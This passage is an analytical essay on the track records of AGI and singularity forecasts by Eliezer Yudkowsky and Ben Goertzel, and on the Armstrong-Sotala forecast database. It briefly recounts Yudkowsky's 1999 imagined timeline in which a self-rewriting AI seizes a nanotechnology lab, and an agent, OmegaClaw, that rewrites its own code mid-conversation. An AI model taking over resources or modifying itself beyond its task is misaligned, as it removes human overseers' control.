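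He based part of his reasoning in the essay on a sum. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, then after the first doubling they think twice as fast, and the next doubling takes only one year. The one after that takes six months. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, and by then the speed is infinite. Physical limits would stop the process before that, but computers could still become far faster first. The four years start only when programs can do the researchers' work, though, and the sum can't be used to predict when that will be.

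Still, he soon had a date in mind. In October 1997, another member of the list complained that people like to put their technological wonders a safe 20 to 30 years away. Yudkowsky (1997) replied, "2008? How safe is that?" in *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*.

In his other early forecast, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that can build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), quotes the forecast from the 1999 version of the essay. Yudkowsky reasoned that laboratories could already make any protein they liked and place single atoms, so they lacked little except the right design. He also mentioned a trend line that reached the atomic scale in about 2035, which he considered out of date, and a figure of 2013 from Eric Drexler, the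 best-known advocate of nanotechnology. He was virtually certain that someone would misuse the technology once it arrived, and he thought it powerful enough to destroy the planet. In January 1999, in *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) had expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody built AI quickly.

This fear explains most of his dates for AI. Also in 1999, he wrote that the most realistic estimate was 2020 for a self-improving AI and before 2015 for a war fought with nanotechnology. If both estimates were right, the war would come first, so he needed AI to arrive earlier than he expected. That September, in *Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that AI researchers would take until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". He would like to have it done by 2005.

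A month later, Yudkowsky posted a "hoped-for timeline" in *The next 100 months* (1999). In it, a Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power on 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning its AI starts to rewrite itself wholesale, at ten it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, and the singularity follows at two in the afternoon. He wrote, "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic." The institute did not yet exist, and he was describing how he thought people ought to bring about the singularity.

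On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a long plan for reaching the Singularity. In the announcement, he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010" (Yudkowsky, 2000). In the plan itself, he preferred 2005 but warned readers that he was not projecting the future (Yudkowsky, 2000). He had chosen 2010 as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and said it was not the most likely date. The 2010 date was therefore a missed deadline rather than a failed forecast, although people who list his predictions sometimes treat it as a forecast.

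The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky helped to found in July 2000, gave a "best guess" that its final-stage AI would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel quotes this forecast but leaves out the next sentence, in which the institute called it only a guess and "heavily contingent on funding levels". According to a remark attributed to Yudkowsky, he arrived at the range by starting with his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely.

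In October 2001, *Posthuman Politics* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave a probability curve for the singularity that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and at 2020. If Yudkowsky meant that less than 5 per cent of the probability lay beyond each end, he was over 90 per cent sure that the singularity would come between those years. He may instead have meant the chance for each single year, in which case much of the probability could have lain after 2020. The forecast was conditional on the world going on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war for instance, and on there being a Singularity Institute. Both conditions held, so this forecast, unlike the institute's, can't be excused by a lack of money.

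### Why he thought a small team could do it

Yudkowsky planned to build what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself. Each improved version is a better designer, so it can find improvements that the previous version missed, until the program surpasses people. Human programmers would therefore only have to build the seed.

This works only if each improvement makes the program good enough to find the next. If the gains shrink too quickly, the program gets stuck, perhaps far below human level. Yudkowsky had little evidence either way. His best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from playing games to designing computer chips. Other programmers could not study it because its source code was not available.

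Yudkowsky expected programs to be good at programming because an AI could have a module built for code, which he called a "codic cortex". People have a visual cortex, which handles sight, but no comparable part of the brain for code. He compared a human programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. The AI would have modules for other subjects too. Each would need to represent the things in its subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on a goal, and invent a design that meets the goal. In the first version, human programmers would write the functions that notice these facts by hand.

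At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that no single project could realistically raise enough money to develop something as complex as a true mind. He intended to give away the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve, and to make it useful as a programming tool. Information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software cheaper could support an entire industry. Companies would improve the AI for profit, and the institute would use their work to build the seed.

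By April 2001 he had changed his mind. He added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete and that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might be possible with fewer resources than he had thought. If that was wrong, the old plan would remain as a fallback.

Earlier that year, a correspondent had asked why his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave four reasons. The main one was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary computers linked together. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. He thought the brain needed so many cells mainly because each fires only about 200 times a second, and that a fast computer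 would not need to make up for such slowness. The third reason was that nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science had advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had stopped asking whether he would ever draw a pension and started asking what he needed to do before the singularity.

The second reason alone could account for most of the change. A factor of 1,000 to 10,000 is ten to thirteen doublings, which takes 15 to 20 years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. He had brought the date forward by 27 years in all. But cheaper hardware helps only someone who knows what program to run on it, so the forecast depended on the first reason, his confidence in a design that nobody had tested. The last reason concerns how soon he needed to act, which is not evidence about AI.

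### What he designed, and why he stopped

Little of the plan existed as software. Flare, a new programming language, was meant to let programs examine and change other programs by storing code, data and the state of a running program in one format that was easy to label and extend. In 2000 Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes on it but no finished design, and he accused himself of "aggravated vaporware". He called the first version of the AI itself "simply an idea" and thought it would take at least a month to turn into a design.

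A year later, in another message headed *What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed what the institute still had to do before work on the AI could start: get tax-exempt status, make the design detailed enough for engineers, find the money, and find and hire the engineers. None of this had been done, but he expected the singularity in about seven years.

The institute also sounded confident about its tools. In its 2001 documentation for the Flare programming language, it expected to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yudkowsky also wrote several versions of a design document called "Coding a Transhuman AI", and then a paper, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". "Levels of Organization" described a mind as layers, from code up to deliberation. By 2005 he was planning to use a successor theory that he considered much deeper. He told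 potential recruits that it might allow a smaller team, but that the members would have to be brilliant.

Garfinkel suspects that this work has not held up, since he knows of no promising later research that builds on it, but he admits that he only skimmed the design document and had not properly read the paper. The later success of a different approach is stronger evidence. The language models that passed the Turing tests described earlier learned what they know from huge collections of text, whereas Yudkowsky had expected programmers to design the parts of a mind and write the first ones by hand.

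Yudkowsky gave up trying to build AI quickly because he came to think it would be dangerous, not because he found it too hard. In 2000 he had been content for the seed AI to improve until it could "decide what to do next". In essays from 2008 about his own mistakes, he explained that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He came to believe that a mind can be extremely intelligent and have any goals at all, so an AI built to his old plan might have killed everyone. From then on, he cared more about finding out how to give an AI safe goals than about speed. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed its priorities too. His change of course is therefore almost no evidence of how hard human-level AI is to build, though it shows how hard he had come to think it was to build safely.

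### Later forecasts and bets

Yudkowsky continued to believe for years that a small team could build general AI. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a few programmers, much like the AI teams of the time, would combine some deep new insights with published research to write a program that could reprogram itself, and this would lead to an intelligence explosion. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology.

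Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", which roughly means data. On this point, AI since then looks more like what Hanson described. Large companies built the leading systems with enormous amounts of both. Yudkowsky's defenders still expect a sudden jump once AI can improve itself, and that claim doesn't depend on the small beginnings he imagined. He gave no date for the jump, so the prediction still can't be scored, but he was probably wrong about how the field would get to human-level AI.

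By 2016 Yudkowsky had stopped predicting specific years for AGI. In a comment on the economics blog where Bryan Caplan wrote, Yudkowsky (2016) said that he did not know when AGI would arrive and that nobody else had good knowledge of this either. As an example, he said that the physicist Enrico Fermi thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before overseeing the first working reactor. Yudkowsky argued that an invention can look fifty years off for a long time, until a breakthrough makes it look five years off, and that even then it may take anywhere from two to twenty years.

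The following January he accepted a date in a bet with Caplan that is still open. Caplan paid him 100 dollars at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back 200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

The bet fits Yudkowsky's pessimism, but he could have accepted it while being much less pessimistic, because he has thirteen years to invest the 100 dollars. With no return above inflation, the two-to-one stakes mean he breaks even if the chance of the world ending is 50 per cent. If he can earn 2 per cent a year above inflation, his money grows to about 129 dollars, and he breaks even if that chance is about 35 per cent (1 − 129/200). At 5.5 per cent a year his money doubles, and he loses nothing even if the world is certain to survive.

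His forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school pupils, is easier to score. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress, looked for a question they disagreed on. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that AI would be able to win one by the end of 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own.

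Yudkowsky did better, since he gave at least twice the probability to what happened. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust him somewhat more on questions like this, by odds of about two to one. But he was willing to put the chance as low as one in six, which is too low to count as predicting the result, and a single contest is weak evidence.

| Made in | Event | Date named | Kind of statement | Verdict |
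|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology | By 2010 | Forecast | Failed |
| 1999 | War fought with nanotechnology | Before 2015 | Forecast | Failed |
| 1999 | A seed AI surpasses people | 2020 | Forecast | Failed |
| 1999 | The singularity | 8 January 2008 | Hope | Not a forecast |
| 2000 | The seed AI project is complete | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target | Not a forecast |
| 2001 | The institute's AI surpasses people | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Forecast, contingent on funding | Failed, unless lack of money excuses it |
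| 2001 | The singularity | Most likely 2008–2010 | Probability curve | Failed |
| 2008 | A small team's AI sets off an intelligence explosion | None | Forecast | Unscorable |
| 2017 | AI with the wrong goals ends the world | Before 2030 | Bet | Still open |
| 2021 | AI able to win gold at the mathematical olympiad | By the end of 2025 | Probability of at least 16% | Happened in 2025 |

### The argument over his record

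In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel worried that readers were taking this on trust, and replied by listing those of Yudkowsky's past predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident. The nanotechnology and AI forecasts were the clearest misses. He also included the debate with Hanson and some arguments about AI risk that he thought Yudkowsky had overrated. He concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

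Many readers objected that the worst examples came from a very young man. One compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Yudkowsky himself asks readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Garfinkel had admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something so old, but he did not think twenty was that young. He replied that few people that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years on the problem. He also thought Yudkowsky's old belief about nanotechnology closely resembled his present one about AI.

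Yudkowsky's youth is a reasonable excuse for the dates he predicted, and nobody should judge a man in his forties mainly by what he wrote at twenty. But it doesn't fully excuse his belief that insight would matter far more than money, hardware or data, which he expressed both in the writings he disowned and in later ones. In 2005 he still thought a few brilliant people with the right theory could build AGI, and at 29 he defended much the same view against Hanson.

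Another complaint was that Garfinkel had hand-picked his examples, and that anyone could compile a similar list for any prominent thinker. Garfinkel had called the examples cherry-picked from the start. He later explained that, while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and had written down the first cases that came to mind. He dropped the claim about every stage because he could not defend it. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky, because he had not weighed the misses against Yudkowsky's originality and long experience. He still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

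Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. Ngo argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have mostly avoided making big claims. Yudkowsky took the dangers of AI seriously long before most people did, and many of them later moved towards his view. Ngo would therefore rely on Yudkowsky to suggest which ideas deserve attention, but correct for his overconfidence when he gives a number.

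Ngo and Garfinkel largely agree about Yudkowsky's record. Ngo accepts that there is a good case for calling him overconfident, and Garfinkel accepts that he is unusually original. They disagree about which matters more when deciding how far to trust him. Ngo's emphasis on originality seems right for someone choosing what to study. It is much less useful to someone who wants a forecast of when AI will arrive, because being first to take AI seriously did not make Yudkowsky any better at guessing the date.

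Both sides agreed that Yudkowsky would deserve more trust if he had learned from his mistakes. Garfinkel pointed out that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early errors, he mostly asked why he had been so slow to see the danger of AI, not why his dates had been wrong. A defender replied with a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" and admits that he was plainly wrong. In the same passage, Yudkowsky excuses his younger self for naming single years, saying that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on forecasts. But by October 2001 he was using a probability distribution himself, and it still peaked at 2008–2010.

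## What has Goertzel predicted since the 1990s, and how have his dates moved?

Around the time he was planning his seed AI, Yudkowsky visited Webmind, a company that was also trying to build general AI, and gave a talk about why its staff should stop. Webmind's leader, Ben Goertzel, had a doctorate in mathematics and later helped popularize the term AGI. He recalled the visit in a 2026 interview with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

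For almost thirty years, Goertzel has worked on one system after another and told audiences how soon general AI could arrive. His best-known forecast, from 2006, was that it could arrive within ten years "if we really tried", so whether the forecast failed depends on whether that condition was met.

### Webmind

Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, Goertzel (2001) gave a long and frank account of what had happened in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*. His design came from the psynet model, a theory he had developed as an academic, in which a mind is a large population of small agents. The agents act more or less independently, but they recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. He admitted that he had mostly learned from the theory how not to build a thinking machine. A prototype he wrote in 1994 did little except use up the computer's memory. He then had the idea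 of spreading the agents over many computers on the Internet, and he began a new version in 1997.

The first money arrived in early 1998 and was enough for a few months. Goertzel wanted to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". In the meantime, the founders planned to support themselves with software that predicted financial markets by reading the news. Goertzel's account doesn't include his original date for the thinking machine, but he wrote that it took longer than he had projected and that he should have seen from the start that it could take several years. He must therefore have expected it sooner at first.

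During 1999 the team divided the program into modules for reasoning, language, learning and motivation. The modules began to work together, and Goertzel thought real intelligence was "just around the corner". But the code couldn't handle the growing complexity, and programmers in Brazil rewrote the core from scratch. Language was the worst problem. The team had tried to make the program learn it by extracting patterns from texts, which is roughly what today's language models do on a vastly larger scale. This didn't work very well, so they fell back on grammar rules written by linguists. Goertzel did not think a real AI could rely on fixed rules, so the team also had to design a program that could grow up, starting as a baby in a simple simulated world of files and directories. It would make sense of a remark about moving house by comparing it with moving a file.

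By the end of 2000, Goertzel believed for the second time that his team had almost finished the system and only had to start teaching it. Version 0.5, from early 2001, was the first to join all the modules. It had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for serious teaching. These faults made each other worse, because finding good settings took many slow experiments. An engineer had just rewritten the core in about 5,000 lines of a faster language when the company, which had at one point employed 130 people, ran out of money. An overseas media company had pulled out after eight months of negotiation, and then much of the next funding round fell through because of a minor scandal about one investor.

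Goertzel called what was left a "¾ finished thinking machine". He compared it to a rocket that engineers have built except for its nosecone, while an investor points out that it doesn't fly. The fraction seems to measure the design and code, since Goertzel claimed in *Webmind* (2001), a summary from the same month, to have a detailed design and a large amount of the code. But the investor has the better argument, because the team had not yet made the baby's way of learning work, so nobody knew whether a finished version would think.

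Goertzel blamed Webmind's failure on bad luck, weak marketing and a lack of long-term funding. He wished he had raised five years' funding at the start, as companies that design new chips sometimes can. But he also wrote that "there wasn't really any way to speed up" the research, because the team had to run into dead ends and back out of them. By this account, more money would have kept Webmind running longer but wouldn't have made the work much faster.

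### Novamente and OpenCog

By 2009 Goertzel was at another company, Novamente. That year a writer for The New Atlantis (2009) reported live on his talk at the Singularity Summit. His plan was again to combine many methods. A mind has several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, events and skills. Goertzel wanted to put them all in one network, where the methods suited to each would help the others, an idea he called cognitive synergy.

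Goertzel had modest results to show. He showed a scene from Second Life, an online virtual world, in which two programmers' characters played with a dog. He also spent a good while on how a program might deal with ambiguous sentences, a problem that the writer remarked researchers had been working on without success since the field began.

OpenCog, an open-source framework, continued this approach. In UX Magazine's *Decentralized AI is the future*, Goertzel calls his present system, Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. He told Shapira that his team was now rebuilding "a couple decades of AGI prototypes" in Hyperon. That seems a fair description of what Novamente and OpenCog produced.

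The blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* (2008) asked whether Goertzel was years ahead of the computing power he needed or a cautionary tale. Version 0.5 of Webmind was hundreds of times too slow, a gap of eight or nine doublings in computing power, or about thirteen years if power doubles every eighteen months. At that rate, computers had made up the difference by the mid-2010s, but Webmind's successors were still prototypes. They were different programs, so the comparison is rough, but Webmind probably lacked more than speed.

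### SingularityNET and Hyperon

Since 2017 Goertzel has worked mainly through SingularityNET. It uses blockchains (shared records that no central party keeps) so that an AGI could one day run on computers worldwide without a single owner. SingularityNET later merged with other blockchain projects to form the ASI Alliance.

Goertzel hopes that a system called Hyperon will become the AGI. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024), Hyperon combines old and new kinds of AI, including large language models, and has its own programming language, MeTTa. In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that the team had spent three years on software to run Hyperon at large scale, and that this "now basically works". The team was still rebuilding the older prototypes on top of that software.

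The first practical result is OmegaClaw, a program that carries out tasks for its user. It relies heavily on a language model, and a symbolic memory records what the program did and why. OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code during a conversation. This sometimes broke it, so the team now makes it try changes on a copy first. Goertzel said that it was not an AGI and that its advantages might not show up on benchmarks. He thought reaching human level would probably also require a different learning method for the language model, so that it could keep learning while people use it.

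Even so, he was excited about OmegaClaw, and called it the first practical system in his AGI career that turned out to be far more capable than he had expected. This is encouraging for OmegaClaw, but it also means that no practical system he worked on in the previous twenty-five years had far exceeded his expectations. He acknowledged that much of the new ability comes from language models that larger companies trained.

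Throughout these projects, Goertzel has believed that the necessary pieces already exist and that someone has to fit them together. In 1999 he thought the parts of Webmind fit like a puzzle. In 2018 he said, "we already have the core algorithms that we need", and in 2026 he said much the same to Shapira. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, he thinks the remaining work is mostly grind, which would explain why his dates are always in the near future. But at Webmind, each time the set of pieces seemed complete, the next experiment showed that one was missing.

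### How the dates moved

Goertzel's 2006 talk was titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes his follow-up, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try", which Shapira dates to 2007. In 2009 Goertzel told the Summit that he had seven years left. All three talks therefore implied a date of 2016.

| Made in | Event | Date named | Lead time | Verdict |
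|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A positive singularity, if we really try | 2016 | 10 years | Depends on the condition |
| 2007 | The same | 2016 | 9 years | Depends on the condition |
| 2009 | The same | 2016 | 7 years | Depends on the condition |
| 2018 | Human-level AI | By 2028 | Under 10 years | Still open |
| 2018 | Human-level AI | 8 December 2026 | 8 years | A joke, not a forecast |
| Early 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027–2032, likeliest 2029 or 2030 | 3–8 years | Still open |
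| Late 2024 | Human-level AGI | 2027–2029 | 3–5 years | Still open |
| February 2026 | People lose their lead in imagination | About 2028 | "A couple more years" | Still open |
| 2026 | Human-level AGI | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 3 years (1–6) | Still open |

Both entries for 2018 come from Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, which collected opinions at a conference in Prague. Goertzel's serious answer was less than ten years. In a poll of attendees, 37 per cent of respondents also expected human-level AI within ten years. On the last day, the speakers suggested dates, almost entirely for fun. Goertzel jokingly chose his 60th birthday and promised to hold AGI back until then so that he would have a great party. Robitzski warned readers that some of these answers were jokes.

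In October 2026 the birthday was two months away, and Goertzel's serious estimates were for a later year. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), he called a breakthrough to human-level AGI in 2026 "possible, not probable". A month later, according to Cryptonewz (2026), he said that people were still better at imaginative leaps and should enjoy it "for a couple more years".

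Goertzel's definition of AGI is demanding. Early in 2024 he told Koetsier, in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, that he meant machines with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". At a summit in Panama that March, he again predicted AGI in three to eight years. Live Science reports that he based this on Ray Kurzweil's projection of 2029, the recent progress of language models, and his own work on Hyperon. He added that he could be wrong and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something". Hyperon deserves the least weight of the three grounds, because in 1999 and 2000 his closeness to his own design had already twice led him to believe he was nearly finished. TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, from later in 2024, gives a narrower range of three to five years.

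Goertzel's forecasts don't quite fit the common saying that general AI is always ten years away. He told Shapira that a human-level AGI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, and far superhuman one or two years after that. Counting from 2029, his central estimate for human-level AGI, this puts the singularity at about 2031. His date for the singularity has therefore slipped by roughly fifteen years in twenty. If he had always put it ten years away, it would have slipped by the full twenty. Most of the slippage came before 2018. His dates have been fairly steady since then, although his 2018 forecast will just miss if the 2029 estimate is right.

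He did worse at predicting how AI would advance. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (July 2020) reported his view that deep neural networks, the technology behind language models, would "run out of steam fairly soon" and that this would prompt a shift to AGI research. "Fairly soon" is too vague to score, but by 2024 he was saying that most AI resources went into such networks. He also admitted to Koetsier that he hadn't quite foreseen how much economic effect AI could have without being general.

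In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, objects that neither man named a definition or a test, and compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed. If the two men are right, Goertzel's 2018 forecast came true more than a year early, though through an approach he had expected to stall.

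### "If we really, really try"

When Shapira suggested that the 2007 talk had been about a decade early, Goertzel replied that its title had made the forecast conditional on people trying. He said the species "certainly didn't" try but was trying now, and Shapira conceded the point.

The condition changes the forecast more than a listener might realise. Suppose that someone sees a 60 per cent chance of general AI within ten years if the world makes a huge effort, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Suppose they also think there is only a 10 per cent chance of the effort. These numbers are invented, but they show how the parts combine:

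0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105

This person could sincerely tell an audience "ten years, if we really try" while thinking there was about a 90 per cent chance that general AI would not arrive in that time. If ten years pass and nobody makes the effort, we can't tell whether the 60 per cent was right, so the forecast can't be scored.

That verdict requires a way to tell whether the condition was met. The titles of the talks don't define what would count as trying, and if nobody settles this in advance, a forecaster can treat any missed date as proof that people did not try hard enough. Goertzel has given hints over the years, and the effort he has in mind seems to have grown. In 2001 he wished for five years' funding for one company. The New Atlantis reports that he closed his 2009 talk by saying the work needed money and C++ programmers. In 2026 his examples of trying were trillion-dollar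 companies and government policies, and he remarked that the United States still had no Manhattan Project for AGI.

His own projects fell short of even the smallest of these. Webmind lasted about three years after its first investment, and more than once the money reached the bank only hours before payroll was due. In 2026 he was setting up a new organisation, OpenBGI, because he needed much more computing power and many more people. By the standard he applied in 2026, nobody was really trying between 2006 and 2016, so the forecast cannot be scored.

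His countdown is harder to defend. If the world was not trying between 2006 and 2009, his estimate should have stayed at about ten years from whenever it started. Going from ten to nine to seven makes sense if the effort had already begun, but then the forecast failed in 2016. It also makes sense if AGI gets closer just as fast without the effort, but then the condition makes no difference. Perhaps this is too much to infer from the titles of talks, which speakers choose to be memorable, but he stated the condition that now excuses the date in those titles.

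In Goertzel's defense, he told Shapira that his message at the time was "we should be really trying". This is a claim about what effort could achieve, and it can be true even if nobody makes the effort, so it doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions.

Goertzel's claim that ten years of effort would be enough still needs evidence, and the closest thing to a test is Webmind, where he had his own design and a staff he had largely chosen himself. The company's failure doesn't refute him, because it had only three years and its effort was tiny by today's standards. But the research fell behind while there was still money, and by his own account spending could not have sped it up. An audience in 2006 had good reason to doubt the claim.

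The recent spending by large AI companies may be a better test of his claim. Goertzel counts it as really trying, and says that it began when ChatGPT woke people up, which was in late 2022. Ten years from then is late 2032, also the end of his current range. If general AI arrives by that date, he will have been right about what ten years of effort can do starting in 2022, though this would not show that ten years would have been enough from 2006, when computers were far weaker. If it doesn't arrive, his claim will look very weak, because the later effort started from a much stronger position.

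Goertzel could object that the companies are spending their money on the wrong design. He told Shapira that training a model and then freezing it is not how we will get to AGI, and that nobody is working on creativity because it isn't needed to make money. But if only work on the right design counts as trying, the condition is still unmet and the ten years have not started. He can't count the companies' spending as the effort he asked for and then say it didn't count if it fails. His forecasts since 2018 avoid this problem because none of them depends on anyone trying.

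## Do the collected forecasts show a common pattern of error?

Simon, Good and the young Yudkowsky all expected human-level AI far too soon, but people remember their forecasts partly because they were so bold. Judging whether forecasters in general make the same mistake requires a larger collection. The best known is the database that Armstrong and Sotala analysed in 2012, in which the clearest pattern is the optimism of six forecasts from before 1980. People still cite the database as evidence that general AI is always about twenty years away, but the data support a much weaker claim.

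### What Armstrong and Sotala found

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the database for the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found. They searched the literature back to 1950 and kept 257 predictions about AI, including philosophical arguments that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong found a date for human-level AI in 95 of them and reduced each to a single year using the rules described earlier. He labelled 62 of these as expert because the forecasters worked in AI or a related field such as software. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and other amateurs.

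The dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between expert forecasts were common, and seven forecasts lay beyond 2100. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) leaves out those seven and reports a standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, of 26 years for the experts and 27 for the amateurs.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two cynical theories about forecasters. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. That is not much more than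 chance would produce, since about 17 per cent would have fallen that close if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of death.

Other checks also count against the law. In the comments on Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80 and found that 31 predictions put AI before the forecaster's death and 34 put it after. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, the split was 19 to 27. If the law were true, lead times would fall steeply with age, since a forecaster of 30 would tend to name a date fifty years away and one of 70 a date ten years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, gives a correlation between age and lead time of −0.017, which is practically zero.

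The other theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away. A date that close makes their work seem important, but nobody can prove them wrong until late in their careers. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 amateur ones (39 per cent). No other range of that width was as common, but nearly two-thirds of all the forecasts fell outside this one.

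Later accounts have stated this finding more strongly than the first one did. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' figure "weak evidence" of a preference, but two years later Armstrong and colleagues wrote of "a strong tendency". In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues call it "moving horizon" bias and describe forecasters as placing AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. They add that the dataset was limited. But most of these forecasters volunteered their dates without being asked, and only about a third placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

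Some of the forecasters may have had a particular calendar year in mind rather than a lead time. One reader of Armstrong's post redrew his chart to bring out the calendar years and thought he saw four or five clusters, with the early forecasts aimed at about 2000. People who share a favourite year will name shorter lead times as it approaches, which is the opposite of a moving horizon. The reader was judging by eye, as Armstrong and Sotala did for much of their analysis.

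Armstrong and Sotala put more weight on the similarity between experts and amateurs, whose lead times had almost the same distribution. They thought both groups might be guessing in similar ways, in which case expertise added nothing. This may be right, but the samples are too small to show it. With groups of 62 and 33, two percentages have to differ by about twenty points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the comparison could miss a fairly large real difference. Amateurs also read what experts write, and a journalist who takes a date from a researcher will have the same lead time whether the researcher's reasons were good or bad.

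### Do failed forecasts look like the rest?

By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had failed. Most were made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest and funding fell sharply. The number of years between a forecast and its predicted date was distributed much the same way in the failed forecasts as in the whole collection, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. In his blog post, Armstrong argued that well-informed, unbiased experts would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce the same distribution as their mistaken predecessors.

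AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objected that this comparison is biased, because a forecast can only have failed if its date has passed. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast human-level AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. If there is still no human-level AI at the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year forecasts have.

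| Forecasts from | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

Three of the six failed forecasts had a lead time of ten years and only one had a lead time of thirty, even though people had chosen ten, twenty and thirty years equally often. Suppose nine more people make forecasts in 2010. The whole collection will have the same proportions as the failures only if six of the nine choose ten years, three choose twenty and none choose thirty. So if failed forecasts have the same mix of lead times as the whole collection, recent forecasters have probably been choosing shorter lead times than earlier ones did. Armstrong and Sotala drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

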